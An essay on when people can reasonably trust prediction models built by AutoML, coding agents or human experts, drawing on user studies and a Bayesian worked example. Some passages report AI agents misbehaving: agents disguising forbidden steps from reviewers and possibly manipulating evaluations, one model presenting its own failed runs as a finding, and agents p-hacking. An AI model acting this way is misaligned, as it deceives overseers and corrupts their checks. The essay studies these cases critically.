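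Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 for the basic packet and 4.1 for the fuller one, a gap of about 1.25 standard deviations. After reading the basic packet, 3 of the 20 students would have deployed one of the models, compared with 16 after reading the fuller one, although the extra pages did not improve the models. The true effect is probably smaller. Every student saw both packets, so they could notice that one lacked something and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The charts also came with written explanations, which replaced the advice a subject expert would normally give, so the charts alone might have had less effect.

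In the third study, the same 20 students sorted 27 pieces of information by their importance for trust. On average, they ranked performance metrics first and visualisations of performance second, ahead of information about how the software had prepared the raw data. But 17 students rejected the models in the basic packet, even though it already contained metrics and several performance charts. Good scores seem to be necessary for people to trust a model, but not sufficient.

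The rankings also fit poorly with the students' decisions. The students put knowing how the software engineered features in 25th place, yet 9 of the 10 who saw the feature-engineering diagram were willing to deploy a model. They gave 24th place to seeing how the tool had split the data into training and test records, which is odd for people who care most about performance metrics. A score means little if the model has already learned from the test records, but professionals can overlook the split too.

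### Better models, less confidence

In *AutoDS*, Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021) gave 30 professional data scientists half an hour to build the best model they could for predicting heart disease, using the records of 303 patients. Half, chosen at random, used AutoDS, a prototype the researchers had built, which trained up to eight models and ranked them on a leaderboard. The others wrote Python code in a notebook that already contained some code and instructions.

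The researchers scored the models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random sick patient than for a random healthy one, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

| | AutoDS | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the final model | 0.919 | 0.899 (8 valid results) |
| People who made an error | 0 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Average time | 4.3 minutes for up to eight models | 15 minutes for the first model |
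| Confidence in the final model, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The difference in score is small and might disappear with new patients, since chance would typically shift a model's score by nearly 0.02 even if all 303 patients served as test cases. The notebook group's errors are more worrying. Some people forgot to hold back test records and therefore reported scores that were much too high, and others reported the wrong metric. AutoDS handled the split and the scoring itself, so its users could not make these mistakes.

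Even so, the people who wrote their own code were more confident about deploying the resulting model. The gap was about one standard deviation, compared with 0.28 for the difference in lay people's trust between human and automatic training. But each group had only 15 people, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.8 standard deviations.

By contrast, the AutoDS group's trust in the technology rose from 2.7 out of 5 before the session to 3.5 afterwards, and all 15 people said they wanted to use the tool in their daily work. Some of this may have been politeness towards researchers who had made the tool. But people can reasonably trust a tool more than its latest model. One of the students in Drozdal and colleagues' research said that a model too inaccurate to deploy wouldn't stop them trusting the tool that made it. A data scientist can welcome software that produces eight candidate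 models in a few minutes and still want to examine a model before a hospital uses it.

### What effort adds to confidence

Wang and colleagues suggest that the notebook users were more confident because they had put time and effort into their models. That confidence could be justified, since someone who writes the code knows which columns they dropped and how they treated missing values, which is evidence about the model that a score doesn't provide. But people may also just be attached to their own work, as in the IKEA effect.

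The AutoDS users also showed signs of attachment. Only 8 of the 15 submitted the model with the highest score. According to the researchers, some of the others had already spent time inspecting and adjusting a different one. Of the seven people who edited the code AutoDS generated, two improved the score, two submitted slightly worse models and three abandoned their changes. Some users changed a setting just to see whether the score moved as they expected, and found this reassuring even when the score fell.

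Passing over the top model can be reasonable, since a simpler model with almost the same score may be easier to explain to a doctor. Effort may also explain only part of the gap in confidence. AutoDS users could see several alternatives to the model they chose, whereas three notebook users built only one model and had nothing to compare it with. AutoDS users also complained that they didn't know why the software had created certain features or chosen a particular algorithm. The notebook group's average confidence includes the seven people who made errors. Anyone who had tested a model on its own training data would have seen an excellent score and, as far as they knew, had good reason to be confident.

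The experiment also can't show whether participants had more confidence in the hand-coded models because a person built them or because they built the models themselves. To test this, a third group could review a colleague's notebook whose model had the same score as the AutoDS model. If they were as confident as the people who wrote their own code, human authorship would matter in itself. If they were only as confident as the AutoDS users, the difference would come from having done the work.

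### Distrust between colleagues

Data scientists in companies often have to judge models that somebody else built with AutoML. For *Fits and Starts*, Anamaria Crisan and Brittany Fiore-Gartland of the software company Tableau interviewed 17 analysts and 12 managers at organisations of many sizes. Eight used AutoML, ten were experimenting with it, and eleven knew about it but had no plans to use it.

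Many of the data scientists' worries were about "citizen data scientists", who know the business but have no formal training in data science. AutoML lets them build models without a data scientist's help. One manager wanted only data scientists to have access to AutoML, and said that acting on models people had slapped together without understanding them was like "giving a loaded gun to a child".

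Crisan and Fiore-Gartland conclude that trust between colleagues, which AutoML appeared to erode, mattered at least as much as trust in AutoML itself. Suppose a data scientist rejects a sales forecast that a marketing analyst made with AutoML. She may have no objection to the algorithm but doubt whether the analyst picked suitable data and would notice if something went wrong. She could then trust the same software when a trained colleague uses it. Someone who reads that a model was "built automatically, without human intervention" has no analyst or colleague whose competence they can judge.

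These doubts had some basis, because AutoML still left most data preparation to people and can't correct for a user who has misunderstood the data. Interviewees also thought a data scientist would probably know how to fix a bad forecast, but an analyst might not.

The experts' view calls for some caution, however. In the AutoDS experiment, nearly half of the professionals who worked by hand made errors that the software would have prevented. One interviewee noted that colleagues with PhDs could always build better models but rarely had time, so the choice was often between a decent model and none. Nearly everyone interviewed was an expert with a professional interest in keeping the work, and only one resembled a citizen data scientist. The interviews are good evidence of what experts think of less trained colleagues, but they can't show how well those colleagues' models performed.

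### Checking a "double black box"

For *AutoML in The Wild* (2023), Sun, Song and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used AutoML at work. Some called it a "double black box" because a machine-learning model is already hard to understand and automation also hides how the model was built.

Users had developed their own checks. Some watched how errors changed during training, or repeated the software's search with different settings and compared the results. An engineer in finance described running AutoML alongside the company's existing credit-scoring model and trusting the new scores if they were close to the old ones. This should catch gross failures, but it would also make a new model look suspicious where it was right and the old one was wrong.

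People required different levels of trust for different jobs. One organisation was satisfied with about 80% accuracy from AutoML in a chatbot, while interviewees in healthcare tended to avoid AutoML. They said medical records were messy and needed an expert's knowledge, and switching from established methods could cost too much. Sun and colleagues link this avoidance partly to algorithm aversion, but rejecting an expensive tool because it suits the data badly is an ordinary business decision.

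One data scientist wanted people to keep making critical decisions because automated tools "cannot take responsibility". Making a model more accurate wouldn't resolve this concern about accountability, but a hospital could address it by naming someone who must approve the model and deal with complaints.

Data scientists also have to vouch for models to other people. Several interviewees drew their own charts for clients because AutoML's were ugly or hard to follow. A client who trusts a model built by AutoML is partly trusting the data scientist who presents it, and that person may not fully understand how the software produced it.

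### Handing the work to an agent

An AI agent writes new code for each project, so it can make mistakes that an AutoML tool's fixed sequence of steps prevents.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (October 2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent for 30 minutes. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. Their task, taken from a real hiring test, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. As the instructions noted, the data did not record who had left, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to invent a substitute label.

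The agent tended to create labels badly. For example, it might label everyone with long hours and few meetings as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model would score very highly, but only because it reproduced the rule that created the label, a problem data scientists call label leakage. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it produced a model of this kind with an accuracy of about 0.90 or more.

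Fifteen participants trained a model. Eleven of the models had label leakage, and none of the participants who submitted them noticed. Four of those participants were classed as experts based on their self-reported data science skills and experience. This is a problem for anyone who ranks performance metrics as the most important information for trust, because the metric was the most misleading information in the notebook.

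Before starting, participants rated their trust in AI for data science and their comfort with delegating such work to it. People with higher ratings finished with more confidence in their output (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were not detectably more complete or valid. The researchers could grade only 17 notebooks for validity, so they would have reliably detected only a correlation above about 0.6, and a weaker link between trust and quality may exist. Still, confidence was a poor guide to quality, since people who trusted AI felt confident in a task where most of the finished models were meaningless. It was also a poor guide in the AutoDS experiment, where people doubted automated models that were at least as good as the handmade ones.

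The more involved people stayed, the better they understood the result (0.73) and the less of the task they finished (−0.59). One designer sent the agent two prompts and submitted a complete notebook, but couldn't explain how the model worked. A data scientist who fully understood his work, including the danger of leakage, completed an eighth of what the task required. The time limit probably made this trade-off stronger than it would be at work, since job applicants had several days for the same test, though without AI.

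Training helped people understand their models but didn't guarantee that they would. Experts scored 51% on questions about their own models and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One experienced data scientist handed everything to the agent, which started three sub-agents, and he ran out of time before reviewing the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said. Ma and colleagues also compared how involved people said they usually were with what they did in the session. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none were more involved. People may therefore overstate how closely they supervise AI when surveyed, although an unfamiliar task could also have changed their habits.

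### When the tool writes and explains its own code

People who used AutoDS liked being able to download a model as Python code, and seven of the 15 read some of the code. An agent normally produces readable code and a written account of its choices, which should address many of the complaints about black boxes.

But an explanation can raise trust without improving judgement. *Waypoint* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not they were correct, while sources could help people judge when to rely on the AI. An agent's explanation also comes from the same system that wrote the code, so if the agent saw nothing wrong with a circular label, its summary is unlikely to mention the problem. Two participants in the October study had agents check the work, and neither check found the leakage.

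Reading carefully may not be enough either. Ma and colleagues had participants review a different flawed analysis without AI. Although 70% noticed that it wrongly excluded people who hadn't adopted the product under study, nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the actual figure was −0.005, practically zero. Readers can find that mistake only by comparing the explanation with the numbers, even if it sounds sensible.

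This is hardest for people working outside their own field. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a developer described releasing a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers were similar. Comparing answers is a sensible way to catch random slips, but two agents that both tend to create circular labels will give similar wrong answers.

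Poor understanding can also cause problems later. In an online experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents made people's code more accurate at first but left them understanding it less. When participants then had to extend the code, those who had used agents were no more accurate than the others, yet people preferred working with agents. Prediction models need similar work after deployment, when somebody has to retrain them or find out why their forecasts have gone wrong. Companies gave the ability to make such repairs as one reason for trusting data scientists over less trained colleagues.

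Trained data scientists who use agents could therefore face the distrust that citizen data scientists already face. When a data scientist wrote a model by hand, her colleagues could assume that she knew what was in it. If an agent wrote it, she might have approved it after a thorough review or a quick glance. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a record of only "accept" or "reject" doesn't show which. Science has a similar problem. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), researchers have few standard procedures for checking code, so the decision to accept what an AI wrote may often rest with one person.

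Data scientists may also lose the chance to learn about a tool by using it. Learning this way seems to have raised their trust in AutoDS. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers, and 17 expected AI companies and governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. People outside those organizations might then have to judge models built by agents they had never tried.

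One response is to restrict what the agent can do, so that trust depends less on reading its work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an industrial agent that analyses product experiments, and attributes its trustworthiness partly to validated tools, knowledge that experts have vetted and a required report format. It warns that an agent that tries to be helpful may start p-hacking (trying analyses until something looks significant) unless people fix the criteria for launching a product in advance. A data scientist could take the same precaution with the employee model by specifying, before the agent starts, what will count as leaving and which variables the model may not use to predict it.

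## When it is reasonable to trust a model because people built it

A data scientist who sets such rules before an agent starts work gives her colleagues a good reason to trust the resulting model. Most participants in the trust experiments, however, knew only that data scientists or experts had taken part. Whether that justifies any trust depends on what people contribute to a model.

Kornowicz and Thommes describe one idea behind this research, that not every user has to understand a model if experts help to build and supervise it. Four premises could support giving weight to human involvement. The first is that experts may make models more accurate, and the second is that a person can answer for errors. The third is that choosing what to predict, and from which data, involves value judgments that a person should make. The fourth is that when people know nothing else about a model, who made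 it is evidence of its quality. Any of these could be true without the others, and they justify different kinds of involvement.

### Experts make models more accurate

Experts know things that the training data don't contain. In a table of 300 patients, an irrelevant measurement may correlate with heart disease by chance, and software that searches for patterns may use it. A cardiologist who has read studies of thousands of other patients can remove the measurement. This may be why features drawn from published research improved the heart-disease model that Kornowicz and Thommes cite.

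But software is now very good at the middle steps of the pipeline. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on its coding and optimisation tasks. Choosing and tuning an algorithm takes much the same skills as these tasks, and in 2021 AutoDS already produced models at least as good as those data scientists built by hand.

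Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents could correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score from separate software and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

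The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their methods, whereas the people had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150, so luck inflates it. In a more informative part of the study, Chen and colleagues gave agents an experienced researcher's idea to start from in 30 new runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The researchers' ideas made no detectable difference to how well the agents did.

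Human knowledge still mattered, because the agents started from a survey of published research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When the researchers removed the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, although each figure comes from a single run. The agents got the experts' knowledge from published work, so the experts didn't have to take part. The same could happen with heart disease, since an agent can read the published research that improved the earlier model.

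Agents do worse when nobody has given them a score to improve. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong gave six models tasks from the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement.

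Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. Similarly, an agent might record missing cholesterol readings as zero and then report that extremely low cholesterol predicts heart disease, whereas a cardiologist would know that no living patient has a cholesterol of zero.

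Success on tests with checkable answers may therefore exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's tests. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolation explains part of these gaps, but they are still a reason not to treat a high test score as proof that a model could run a whole project.

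When a heart-disease model has clean records and an agreed measure of success, wanting it to be accurate is now a weak reason to have a person choose the algorithm. It is a better reason to have a cardiologist define the disease beforehand and check strange results afterwards, though even that could change quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. But METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

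### A person can answer for errors

Software can't take responsibility, as one of Sun and colleagues' interviewees objected. Having people take responsibility for a model could justify trust in two ways. People who expect blame for mistakes have a reason to prevent them. And if the model harms a patient anyway, the patient has someone who must explain what happened and put it right.

However, neither benefit requires a human trainer. A hospital is responsible for its X-ray machines even though nobody on its staff could build one, and it can be just as responsible for a model that software trained. A human trainer also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for the model. The data scientist may have been a contractor who left years ago, with no power to switch the model off and no obligation to talk to patients. Patients need someone who is responsible for using the model now.

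Holding someone responsible for a model does little good if that person can't tell what might go wrong. A hospital director who approves a model she can't assess may lose her job if the model fails, but that threat couldn't have helped her find the fault. A data scientist who built the model by hand would at least know where to look for the fault.

Automated work makes this problem worse. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies of AI agents doing safety research at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, written up in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed a biased or mistaken impression. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe even if no agent deliberately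 sabotages the work. In that case, the person who signed the safety assessment could still take the blame, but their signature would not have protected anyone from the AI.

Good records can partly solve the problem. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training began, including the data, the settings and the reasons for choosing it. The system then locked the paper so the agent couldn't invent a better explanation after seeing the result. A second AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially. Separate software scored only approved methods. Many human data scientists leave a far poorer record of what they did and why.

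These checks didn't prevent all cheating. A review of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. The true number could be higher, since AI systems also did the reviewing. Chen and colleagues also warn that an agent more intent on a high score might manipulate the evaluation itself.

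A hospital can reduce its dependence on such records by testing the finished model on its own patients. It can discover that the model misses half the women with heart disease without understanding every line of code. If the hospital can also withdraw the model and must compensate people whom the model harms, patients have better protection than a human trainer alone could give them. The need for accountability is therefore a reason to ask who deploys a model and how they checked it, but a reason to ask who trained it only if that person is still needed to explain or repair it.

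### Someone should judge the values in a model

Some choices in building a model have no technically correct answer. Suppose a court wants to predict which prisoners would commit another crime after release. Its records show only who was arrested again, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. A model could predict arrests very accurately and still treat people from heavily policed neighbourhoods unfairly. Better optimisation wouldn't fix this, because the fault lies in the court's choice to predict arrests.

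AI agents don't remove the need for such choices. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people chose the ten faults and the tests for them. They also decided to reject any method that significantly worsened the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They didn't protect other abilities this way, and the researchers acknowledge that the methods may have harmed some of them. At Arcadia Impact, the measures that agents tried to improve often failed to capture the purpose of the task, so somebody has to notice when a score no longer reflects what people care about.

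Some value judgements can wait until the model is finished. Let *p* be a patient's predicted probability of heart disease, *F* the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of a missed case. Sending the patient for more tests does less expected harm than doing nothing if:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should test everyone with a risk above 10%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 25%. A person has to choose this ratio, because the formula for the threshold takes it as an input. That person needn't have trained the model, and can change the threshold later without retraining it. The choice of what to predict is much harder to correct after training, so people's judgement matters most before training starts.

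Developers also bring biases, which worried some of Ashoori and Weisz's participants. A data scientist who has never been stopped by the police may see nothing wrong with using arrests as a measure of crime. The people a model affects may judge these questions better, because former prisoners know how arrests happen in their neighbourhoods and patients know what it is like to wait for the results of an unnecessary scan. If values are the reason to involve people, "a team of data scientists" may therefore be the wrong group to choose.

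The premise survives this objection if it is revised to give more weight to the people who live with the results than to professional developers, and more to deciding what the model is for than to training it. Those people will disagree among themselves, so consulting them won't settle everything. Patients with a family history of heart disease, for example, might accept many more false alarms than other patients would. The people consulted also need someone to explain what their choice would do, such as how many healthy people would be sent for scans at a 10% threshold. Developers and software can both help explain this.

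People may have good reason to make the value judgements themselves rather than leave them to an AI system. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. Even if a model argued better than most philosophers, people may be entitled to a say in decisions about their own health or liberty, whether or not they would decide more wisely than a machine. That entitlement would give them a reason to object to even an accurate model built without them. However, Díaz and Smith found very few experts, let alone patients, helping to formulate the problem, so the fact that people built a model is poor evidence that anyone considered its value judgements carefully.

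### Who built a model is evidence about its quality

A patient may know nothing about a model except that experts built it. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which this should raise her confidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the model is good, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is poor. Suppose that half of all heart-disease models are good enough for hospital use, so the odds that a model is good are 1 to 1. Suppose that experts built 60% of the good models and 40% of the poor ones. The likelihood ratio for "built by experts" is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Learning that experts built a model therefore raises the odds that it is good to 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of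 60%.

Now the hospital tests the model on its own patients. Assume that a good model passes this test 90% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time, whoever built it. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so a pass is much stronger evidence than the label. If the model passes, the odds for an expert-built model are 1.5 × 9, or 13.5 to 1:

| What the hospital knows | Chance the model is good, builder unknown | Chance the model is good, built by experts |
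|---|---|---|
| No test result | 50% | 60% |
| The model passed one test | 90% | 93% |
| The model passed two independent tests | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| The model failed one test | 10% | 14% |

The label adds 10 percentage points before the test but only 3 after the model passes. It also does little to justify trusting a model that fails. Ashoori and Weisz's participants were therefore right to give more weight to how a model was trained and tested than to who trained it.

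All these numbers are invented, and the real likelihood ratio could be quite different. For a task with a clear score, the results from METR and from Chen and colleagues suggest a ratio close to 1, or below 1 if a capable agent would otherwise have built the model. With a ratio of 0.8, learning that experts built the model should lower the probability that it is good from 50% to 44%. For a badly defined task, Epoch's tests suggest a ratio above 1, because they found that models have weak judgement. Nobody appears to have measured the ratio for the models that hospitals and courts buy.

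Sellers can also weaken the evidence by advertising experts who did very little. If the makers of poor models claim expert involvement as often as the makers of good ones, the claim is not evidence that a model is good. A specific claim, such as "Three cardiologists defined the disease and reviewed every missed case", is more useful than "developed with experts" because it is harder to make honestly and a hospital can check it with the cardiologists.

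The table also assumes that the test is equally reliable for every model, which is reasonable when the hospital runs the test but not when the builder does. Builders can forget to hold back test records, as some data scientists did in the AutoDS experiment. Suppose such mistakes let 30% of poor expert-built models pass their builders' own tests, instead of 10%. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.3, or 3. The odds for an expert-built model that passes are 1.5 × 3, or 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. That is lower than the 90% for a model of unknown origin that passed the hospital's own test, so the hospital should have more confidence in the model of unknown origin. Agents can make equally serious mistakes, as the label leakage in Ma and colleagues' study showed, so the same caution applies to scores agents report for their own work.

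A hospital can also count expertise twice. If cardiologists improved a model by removing a useless measurement, the test score already includes that improvement, so their involvement shouldn't raise the hospital's trust any further. After a good test, their involvement matters mainly for things the test didn't cover. For example, a model that performs well on patients in their sixties may fail on patients in their thirties. Until the hospital tests it on the younger group, knowing that cardiologists chose the inputs with those patients in mind would be a fairly good reason for extra confidence.
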